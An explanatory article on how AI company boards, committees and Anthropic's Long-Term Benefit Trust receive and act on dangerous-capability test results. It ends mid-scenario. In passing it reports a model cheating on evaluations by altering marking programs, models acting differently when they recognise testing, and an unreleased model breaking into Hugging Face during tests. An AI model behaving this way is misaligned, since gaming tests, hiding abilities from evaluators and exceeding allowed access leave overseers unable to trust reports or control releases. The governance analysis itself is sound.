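# How AI company boards and trusts oversee safety test results

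## What are these bodies, and why have them oversee safety tests?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Executives and their staff run the tests, read the results and usually decide whether to sell the model. At some companies, a group above the executives also has a role in what happens after the tests. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, this is the Safety and Security Committee, a few directors who oversee safety and can delay a release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a board of directors and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect and remove some of its directors. Both arrangements use ordinary parts of American company law to oversee safety, which is an unusual use for them.

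### Boards, committees and trusts

A board of directors has formal authority over a company's affairs. Stockholders elect the directors, who meet from time to time and decide by majority vote. The chief executive and other executives, known as management, run the company day to day. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do, and in practice it does the latter. According to *The Delaware Way*, an explainer on a state website, directors set the company's long-term plans and hire and fire its executives. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes principles of corporate governance, adds that the board should oversee risk by specifying how much and what kind the company will accept and by watching how management handles it.

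The people who supervise a company and the people who manage it can overlap. Some countries put them on separate boards, but American companies have a single board, and the chief executive often sits on it. An executive who wants to release a model may therefore also have a vote on the board that oversees the release.

A board committee is a small group of directors to whom the full board delegates a subject, such as pay, audit or safety. Under Delaware law, a committee can exercise almost all the board's powers, but only as far as the board's resolution or the company's bylaws allow. A safety committee might have authority to stop a release or might only hear a quarterly report, and you can't tell which from its name. Companies also set up ethics boards of outside advisers and review groups of staff. People easily confuse these with board committees, but their members are not directors and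 don't share the board's legal authority.

A trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold property, such as shares, for the benefit of certain people or, less commonly, for a purpose. A Delaware company may give one class of its stock the right to elect one or more directors, and only the holders of that class can then vote to remove those directors without cause. Anthropic created Class T stock with this right and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped to design the trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a "purpose trust", whose trustees must use their votes to keep the company to its mission as well as to profit. The trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors but do not run the company or sit as a second board, so Anthropic called the trust "a different kind of stockholder" when announcing it in 2023.

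Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines this as a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of such a company may weigh safety against profit. In July 2026, a Delaware court held that they need not maximise stockholder value even when they approve a change of control, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026).

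### From a test score to a decision

A safety evaluation is a test of whether a model has a dangerous ability or behaves unsafely. In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a beginner break into a company's network. Testers build 40 practice networks, hide a weakness in each, give the model some common hacking tools and count how many networks it breaks into. The previous model broke into 9, and the new one breaks into 26. The testers report that number along with which version of the model they used, whether they had switched off its tendency to refuse, and how many attempts it had at each network.

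The developer's safety framework determines what follows from a result of 26 out of 40. This framework is a published policy in which the company commits to test for certain dangers and act on what it finds. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has promised to add safeguards or hold back. METR, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

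Suppose the invented company had set its threshold at 20 break-ins. The model has passed it, so the company may not release the model until certain safeguards are in place. These might include a filter that catches requests for attack code, checks on who opens an account, and better protection against theft of the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risk, calls promises of this form "if-then commitments." Some frameworks have more than one level. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which METR quoted in December 2025, a model at the "High" level needed safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needed them during development.

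Real thresholds are rarely as clear as 20 out of 40. In that same version, OpenAI's "High" level for biology depended on whether a model could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, meaning help beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. A count of correct answers can't settle whether help is meaningful. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. They graded the companies' written frameworks, which may be better or worse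 than what the companies do.

The score itself is also uncertain. If the invented model had managed 18 break-ins, it would have stayed below the threshold, but more attempts or better tools might have raised its score to 25. Roughly for this reason, OpenAI's framework treated any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Models are also increasingly likely to recognise that they are being tested and to behave differently than in ordinary use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In 2025, several developers said they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution.

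Somebody has to judge whether an ambiguous result counts as crossing a threshold, and then whether the safeguards are good enough. A director or trustee who oversees safety tests is mostly overseeing those judgments, which are harder to check than the arithmetic.

### The argument over who should see the results

If nobody oversees the executives, they make the judgment themselves, and they gain from a release. A new model brings in revenue, and a late one loses customers to a competitor. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), note that commercial pressure might lead companies to cut corners on safety. Even an executive acting in good faith will probably find 18 out of 40 more reassuring with a launch date in mind than without one, and the obvious remedy is to show the result to someone with no stake in the launch. Stelling and colleagues point out that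 in other dangerous industries, independent checks help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Yet seven of the twelve AI companies they assessed scored zero for the involvement of internal audit, the staff who examine a company's own controls and report to the board.

Anthropic made a broader version of the case in 2023. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over harms it causes them, but the general public, who would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe, has no contract with the company and no way to bargain. Company law usually makes directors answer to stockholders. Public benefit status lets directors consider everyone else's interests but doesn't make them accountable to anyone else, and Anthropic presented the trust as a way to supply that accountability. The trustees could, for instance, ensure that the company's leaders had reason to evaluate future models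 carefully for catastrophic risks and not to put being first to market above everything else. This is Anthropic's account of its own design, so it is evidence of what the company intended but doesn't show whether the trust works.

Another reason to have these bodies oversee safety tests is that few others are in a position to do it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no established mechanism existed as of February 2026 for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A board is already inside the company and can give the executives orders. Schuett writes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) that a board has significant influence over management compared with other actors.

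The argument from incentives only partly fits an ordinary board. Stockholders elect most directors, and companies often pay directors in shares, so a director who is entirely independent of the chief executive can still gain financially when the company releases a model. Under Delaware law, owning shares does not by itself give a director of a public benefit corporation a conflict of interest when weighing profit against the public benefit. The argument is therefore stronger for trustees without shares, or for directors whom such trustees elect, than for boards in general.

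The argument against having boards oversee safety tests is that directors may not know enough to do it well. Many directors work part-time and rely on information from management, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier observe, so the people being overseen write most of what the directors read. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, although *The Delaware Way* adds that directors should read such reports critically.

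Test results are hard to read critically without technical knowledge. In the invented case, management could truthfully tell the board that the model had scored 18 out of 40, below the threshold, and leave out that the testers had allowed it only one attempt at each network. A director who had never run such a test might not know to ask about attempts. Experts face this difficulty too. Much testing is red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can change what the team finds. Finding no weaknesses therefore doesn't show that the risk is low.

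Both arguments can be right, because incentives and knowledge are separate problems. The staff who understand a test best usually work for the people who want to release the model, and someone with no stake in the company may never have seen a test of this kind. Schuett proposes using internal audit to bring independent information to the board, but he also reports the complaint from other industries that internal auditors arrive too late and side with management. The objection means that a committee's existence proves little until one knows what information its members receive and what they can do about it, though it does not show that oversight by directors is pointless.

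### Four powers

A board, committee or trust can have up to four powers when a company gets a test result: to be informed of it, to advise the company, to block its decisions and to dismiss its leaders. Companies grant these powers in different combinations, and public descriptions of "oversight" often don't specify which ones a body has.

The power to be informed is a right to receive results or to ask for them. A summary includes only what its author chose to put in, so someone who can ask questions may learn more, such as how many attempts the model had at a test. Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request information, though Morley and colleagues note that the company may refuse on certain grounds, such as protecting confidential customer data.

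A body that can only advise may tell the decision-makers that 26 break-ins is too many, but they can release the model anyway. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier say this is usually the position of an ethics board, which generally cannot force the directors to do anything. They say its influence depends on whether it can communicate directly with the board of directors, whether the two have a good relationship, and whether the directors care mainly about something else, such as profit or prestige. Advice can still matter, particularly when it would be awkward to ignore the adviser.

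Blocking means stopping or delaying a particular decision. The full board can do this because management works under its direction, and a committee can do it if the board has delegated that authority. Blocking is the only one of the four powers that acts directly on a release, and it depends heavily on timing. If a committee hears about the 26 break-ins the week after launch, it can no longer delay the release. It would have to argue for withdrawing a product that people already use, which is much harder.

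A board can dismiss and replace the chief executive, and the holder of a share like Anthropic's Class T stock can do the same to the directors whom that share elects. For a trust, this is an indirect way to influence how the company responds to a test result. The trustees would have to remove directors and elect others, the new directors would have to win a majority vote of the board, and the board would then have to instruct management, all before the release date. The threat of dismissal may have more effect than dismissal itself, since a director who expects to lose the seat over a reckless release has a reason to ask harder questions beforehand, but only if the director believes that the trustees would find out.

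## What do directors and trustees learn about test results, and from whom?

Directors and trustees learn about test results mostly from the company that ran the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published how results reach the board. Anthropic promises to send its board and the trust a particular document two to four times a year. OpenAI gives its Safety and Security Committee the right to ask for information but doesn't promise to send it any particular document.

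### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, Anthropic publishes a document called a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models that the public can use on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover any model that only Anthropic's staff use if the company has determined that the model could pose much greater risks of sabotage by the model or of a sudden speed-up in AI research than those in an earlier report.

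A Risk Report describes which catastrophic risks Anthropic examined, how each model performed in tests, and what safeguards the company has. Anthropic must also give its judgment of how much risk remains after the safeguards, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report also reviews changes to safeguards since the last one and decisions to start using a new model inside the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research organisation, compares these reports with system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside a new model. Both contain test results, but a Risk Report adds an assessment of overall risk and Anthropic's reasons for going ahead. Those reasons are probably more useful to a director than another table of scores, because someone without technical training can question them.

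Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. They don't have to cover breaking into computer networks, so the 26 break-ins by the invented model might not appear in one unless Anthropic chose to add the subject.

Anthropic's experts write the draft report. They ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether plans for development and release can go ahead. After approving the report, they "promptly" send it to the board and the trust, along with their decision and the internal comments.

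Directors and trustees therefore normally learn of a decision after executives have made it. However, the board and the trust must both approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is the argument that other companies' models already pose a similar danger, so Anthropic's own would add little.

The internal comments are useful because a director can see where Anthropic's own staff thought the analysis was weak, which a polished final report might hide. The chief executive and the officer also receive any comments from outsiders, but Anthropic doesn't list those among what the board and the trust receive.

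From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic used two other documents. A Capability Report set out the evidence on whether a model had reached a capability threshold, and a Safeguards Report covered whether the protections were strong enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the February 2026 change, publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The two reports were meant to show whether a particular model met that condition, and the board and the trust received them before Anthropic released the model.

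Risk Reports cover more ground, but their timing follows the calendar rather than model releases, so Anthropic could release a model in March and publish its next Risk Report in June. If the new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model, but the policy doesn't require it to show the board or the trust that analysis first. The trust gets regular briefings on subjects including training and test results, though "regular" could mean weekly or twice a year. Anthropic made these briefings a formal requirement in April 2026. The new arrangement probably gives trustees a better understanding of the company's risks as a whole but makes it harder for them to see the evidence before a particular release.

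Outsiders may also review a Risk Report. Anthropic must arrange a review if the trust asks for one, a power the trust gained in April 2026. It must also arrange one if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Otherwise, a review is optional. Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. Together, they see nearly everything, and they can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

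Directors could read the report more than a month before they get the outside reviewers' comments. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It intends to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust do theirs, and may require this later.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places the committee at the end of a chain of reports and recommendations. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI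 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the steps below are those of the April 2025 version.

Suppose the invented model belonged to OpenAI. Its 26 break-ins would come from an automated test, for which the company sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff put the result into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how people interpret it, such as the number of attempts at each network. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. They can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a closer look, such as attacks by human experts or tests by an outside organisation.

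If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, matches each one to a safeguard, and estimates how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose different conditions, such as limiting access at first to vetted security professionals.

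The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, receives the group's recommendation and makes the final decision. That person can reject the advice or decide without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The members therefore depend on the executives they advise for their positions, though their advice may still be good.

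OpenAI says little about what directors see. It gives the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes", and the committee can review decisions and require reports and information from the company's leadership. OpenAI may send the committee every Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report and recommendation, but it does not commit to doing so. On paper, the committee has to request them from the executives whose decisions it reviews. The framework is more specific about ordinary employees, who may request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation.

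At least one committee member, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, should know what to ask for. He joined in September 2026 and wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he hoped to provide expertise. He will still depend on tests by management's staff, because the framework gives the committee no testers of its own. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which evaluated models for catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety.

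### Where information gets lost

Summarising causes some of the loss. Suppose the testers' logs show that the invented model found the weakness in six more networks but ran out of time before it could get in. A Capabilities Report has room for that detail, but when the Safety Advisory Group turns two reports into a recommendation, it may reduce the result to "High, safeguards sufficient". Even if everyone has done their job properly, a director who reads only the recommendation doesn't learn that the score could easily have been 32.

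Anthropic reduces this problem by sending the board and the trust the report itself, although a part-time director may still read only the opening pages of a long document. Anthropic must also share the full version with at least 200 employees, some of whom would probably notice if it were misleading. Before July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance got the full version. They now get one with minimal redactions because the company decided some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

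Testers may also have had too little time. The first version of Anthropic's policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. Anthropic later found that this schedule forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. A tester with two days may miss abilities that the same tester would find in two weeks, and a director can't tell from the score whether this happened. Neither company's policy sets a minimum period for testing a model.

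Results can also change after people have started to act on them. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's position was that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. On 1 September, after more tests, the company concluded that Astra had reached it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A director who was briefed in mid-August and heard nothing more would have had out-of-date information within about two weeks. OpenAI reached its conclusion before releasing Astra, but if it had released the model based on the earlier assessment, the committee would have learned of the higher risk after customers already had the model.

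Public release is only one of the deadlines for reporting test results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers separate safety measures for research, internal use and public release. A committee that saw only a pre-release report would learn nothing about the months when staff were already using the model.

Managers also choose what to pass on. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the Risk Report before the board sees it, so they can ask for changes. The staff comments that go with the report might reveal that they had softened a conclusion, but only if the board receives the comments in full. Anthropic doesn't specify whether directors get the originals or a summary. At OpenAI, leadership supplies whatever the committee requires, but the committee can't easily require a document that it doesn't know exists. Even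 an executive acting in good faith may leave out a result to save the directors' time, believing that the test was flawed. The directors then couldn't judge for themselves whether it was.

Sometimes nobody in the company has the information. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The board therefore could not have received a warning from monitoring. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing power the company needs. Directors could have asked about the circular reasoning in the old arrangement, in which the company decided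 how closely to watch a model based on its own estimate of how dangerous the model was.

### Three figures for one model

Test results can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In June 2026, METR published estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

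A model cheats when it passes a task without doing it as intended, for instance by finding the answers or altering the marking program. Testers can count that attempt as a failure, which lowers the time horizon, count it as a success, which raises it, or discard it, which usually gives a result in between.

A director who heard only the 11.3-hour figure would learn that Sol succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about a day and a half of work. She might reasonably conclude that a supervisor who checks Sol's work every day could keep up with it, and that the existing safeguards are enough.

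Another director is told the figure is 71 hours, nearly two working weeks. A model that can work that long without help could do a lot before anyone looked at the results. This director might still favour release, but would probably want to know who monitors the model when OpenAI's own staff use it.

A director who hears "more than 270 hours" will think of almost seven weeks of skilled work, or possibly more. He might conclude that Sol can do a research project by itself and that OpenAI is close to its threshold for AI self-improvement. He could easily want to delay the model until he saw much stronger safeguards.

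All three are responding sensibly to what they have heard, yet the largest figure is more than twenty times the smallest. It's also hard to say which figure is the cautious one. Counting cheating as failure is the right choice for a customer who wants to know how much work the model will do without cheating. For a director worried about danger, it may be the least cautious option, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly, and scoring the attempt as a failure could understate its abilities.

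A director couldn't learn from any of the three figures that Sol had cheated, let alone that it had cheated often enough to change the estimate this much. The cheating may matter more than the time horizon. Under OpenAI's framework, it would probably count as evidence against the claim that a model reliably follows instructions, which is one of the claims the company can use to argue that a model won't cause harm by itself. A useful two-sentence briefing could say that Sol's time horizon is somewhere between 11 and more than 270 hours, and that the range is so wide because the model cheated and the testers can't be sure what it would have managed honestly.

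### Ways around management

Staff can sometimes reach directors without going through the executives concerned. At Anthropic, they can report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously. The available recipients must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't answer to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company updates the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it couldn't substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. A revised reporting policy, published in March 2026, also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026).

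Most complaints made this way reach the board in a quarterly update that the company writes, perhaps three months later. The Responsible Scaling Policy guarantees that a director receives any complaint about the officer, but it doesn't guarantee this for complaints about the chief executive. It also doesn't mention sending the quarterly updates to the trust. The procedure is for breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks a test was too easy but within the rules has nothing to report. That employee would do better to comment on the draft Risk Report, since the board and the trust receive the internal comments.

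OpenAI's employees can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework. The company commits to tracking and investigating these concerns, but the framework includes no commitment to pass them on to the Safety and Security Committee. Whistleblower laws may also protect staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, so directors could also learn of concerns from public statements.

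Directors and trustees can also learn test results from outside evaluators without going through management. METR published its three figures for Sol, so any OpenAI director could read them without asking an executive. When outsiders review a Risk Report, Anthropic asks them to state publicly whether they disagree with the report's main claims, so trustees who requested such a review wouldn't have to rely on a manager's account of the findings. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for their opinions, but these go to the group as part of its evidence, not directly to directors.

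Neither company promises in its policy that an evaluator will brief directors or trustees in person, where they could ask questions. Anthropic hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review could reveal that a Risk Report was late or that the trust never received one, but the reviewer doesn't assess whether the company's decisions were sound.

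### Disclosed breaches and private papers

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the policy. It had finished its most recent round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced some of the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to show that models had the safety margin the policy called for. Some of its evaluations also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as keeping the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step.

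Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, especially since the company used the time to improve the tests. The missing techniques are more serious, because they are a real example of the problem in the invented case, where testers allow only one attempt at each network. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. That may well be right, but a director who saw only the scores could not have checked.

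Anthropic found these four shortfalls in its own review. It wrote that an internal Capability Report had recorded the missing techniques, so anyone who received that report could have read about them. It did not say whether it had told the board or the trust about any of the shortfalls before making them public.

Neither company publishes its board minutes or the papers its directors receive. Anthropic's quarterly updates on possible breaches and its briefings to the trust are also private. Outsiders can read the public version of a Risk Report, in which Anthropic must disclose when it has removed something and tries to explain why. OpenAI commits to publishing test results and its reasons for releasing a model, though it may summarise or redact them. These documents show what each company told the public about a model, but not what its directors knew when it came out or whether any of them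 had asked how the testers got their numbers.

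## What powers do Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust have?

Anthropic's board can order the chief executive to hold back a model, or replace him. The trust has no disclosed power to do either and has to act through the directors it elects. It is meant to fill four of the board's seven seats. One of those four became vacant in May 2026. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, the trust apparently needs other people's agreement to fill one of its seats.

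### How the trust got its share

In 2021, soon after it was founded, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early round of fundraising. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design and turn the committee into a trust. When a later round closed in 2023, the company amended its charter, which sets out the rights of each class of shares, and gave the new Class T stock to the trust. It also created a board seat for investors in that round and later ones.

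Class T stock pays nothing, and the trustees can't sell it. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), draws on a reading of the charter shortly before the public share sale. The trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one. This didn't change the trust's power, which comes from the class of stock, not the number of shares.

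The trustees vote that single share together. The trust agreement presumably sets the rules for settling disagreements among them, but it was not public when loops wrote in early October. Anthropic also had not published a separate voting agreement, which loops thought could require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Outsiders could see how many directors the trust elects, but without those two documents they could not tell how freely it chooses them.

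The trust gained the right to elect directors in stages. Under the 2023 design, according to Morley and colleagues, it would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that its effects on outsiders grow as it matures. It also called the trust an experiment and wanted room to correct it. The final stage was due in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had already raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust's share has grown to four.

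### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected new members in consultation with Anthropic. No one outside the group has a vote, including investors who would prefer a more accommodating trust, so if a trustee does the job badly, it's up to the other trustees to notice. Trustees serve one-year terms and, according to Anthropic (2026), hold no equity in the company. The short terms could discourage dissent, since a trustee who falls out with the others may not get another year.

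The trust had four members in late October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, has served since 2023 and chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, joined in 2025. Ben Bernanke, an economist who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026. The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard. Anthropic announced his appointment on 21 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence.

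The trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in January 2026, but he has almost certainly left the trust. He had co-led California's working group on advanced AI models, and Anthropic presented him as an expert on law, governance and international affairs. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, a summary of a Fortune article, lists only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke alongside Stubbs. It adds that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies. That leaves four trustees and one vacancy, which accounts for all five seats without Cuéllar. It is unclear when or why he left.

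Only one of the five founding trustees, Shah, remains. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at a US government institute, according to Anthropic's account, reproduced in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He now sits on OpenAI's board. People who know enough about AI to question a test result tend to have other jobs in the field, which can make it hard for them to stay on the trust.

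Anthropic's share prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise. Yet none of the four current trustees became known for work in that field, and thezvi concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, although a trustee doesn't need to be an AI researcher to ask a good question. Stubbs, for example, has written that research using AI is hard to reproduce because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so he might well ask how many attempts the invented model had at each practice network.

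### The seven seats

The table shows the board as loops described it on 7 October 2026, before the share sale. Anthropic never said that the trust had chosen Liddell, so loops inferred it by elimination.

| Director | Background | Who elected the director |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic, chair of the board | Common stockholders |
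| Yasmin Razavi | Investor | Preferred stockholders, who are mostly outside investors |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | Jay Kreps held the seat until May 2026 | The trust |

Kreps probably resigned because of a conflict of interest, in loops's view. No successor appears to have been announced by the time Anthropic's shares began trading.

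Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Buyers in an offering normally pay and receive their shares within a few days, so this one had almost certainly closed by the end of the month. Under the prospectus, the founders would receive a special share just before closing that carries a narrow majority of the votes on every director the trust doesn't elect.

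The sale also seems to have changed the trust's own seats. The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports in more detail that the trust elects three directors by itself and other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. HeadTopics reposts other outlets' news, so it would be a weak source by itself, but thezvi read the prospectus separately and also found that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others. Anthropic also writes that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove these directors, which leaves room for an exception.

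HeadTopics expects the founders to control the nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus published by The Standard, says that Daniela Amodei is a member. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a company in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has that power, so an executive can help decide who fills one of the trust's own seats.

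### Who decides on a release

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model, and the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require a vote of the board or the trust before each release. The board could still step in, but a director would have to learn of a problem in time and raise it with the other directors.

The board approves changes to the policy. Anthropic consults the trust about them but doesn't need its consent. The trust comes closest to a veto when a Risk Report relies on the danger of competitors' models, because both the trust and the board must then approve the report.

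This approval right gives the trust limited control. Given the timing of Risk Reports, a refusal would often come after the release, and it is unclear what would then happen to the model. The right also comes from a company policy, which the board could amend to remove it after hearing the trustees' objections. The trustees' best protection would be the votes of the directors they had elected.

Otherwise, the trust's role is advisory. Anthropic says the trust selects directors and advises the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI. In 2023, the company did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and thought they would focus mainly on extreme events. Most model releases are ordinary business, but a release can also be an extreme event, and a trustee would need to see the test results to tell the difference.

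The charter gives the trust a right to advance notice of actions that Anthropic describes as able to significantly alter the company or its business. loops gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to the directors they elected, who could vote against the plan, but it doesn't let the trustees forbid it.

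Selling access to a model probably doesn't count as transferring it, because customers send requests to a model that stays on computers Anthropic controls. A transfer would more naturally mean handing over the model itself. If so, the trust could receive formal notice of a deal to share a model with a business partner but not of a launch to millions of people. Anthropic would have amended its charter again before the share sale, and it's unclear whether the notice rules changed.

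The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive under the powers in the prospectus, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trustees could tell directors they had lost confidence in him and remove a director who disagreed, at least from the three seats the trustees fill by themselves. But they can't tell a director how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and have to use their own judgment, even when they know the trustees could remove them.

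### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard. The trust elected Narasimhan and, according to loops, Liddell. Neither is an Anthropic executive or has a background in testing AI models. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, as Anthropic noted when he joined the board. Drug companies must show their trial results to a regulator before they can sell a new medicine, so he has long experience with outside review of evidence.

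The Reuters report in The Standard names the committee's members but doesn't describe its mandate, so it doesn't show whether the committee reviews test results or can delay a release. Its members should still receive Risk Reports, as all the directors do. Even if the committee only reviews those reports, it could still be useful if its members have time to question the people who ran the tests, which seven busy directors are unlikely to do together.

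Authority to delay a release would be far more important. If the board had delegated it to the committee, two directors chosen by the trust could hold back a model without a vote of the full board, which would give the trust considerable influence over releases. If the committee only advises, its members have to bring their concerns to the board and win enough votes there.

### Counting the votes

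Imagine Anthropic had built the model that broke into 26 of 40 practice networks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved its release for Friday. Narasimhan thinks the safeguards are too weak and asks the board to delay the launch by a month.

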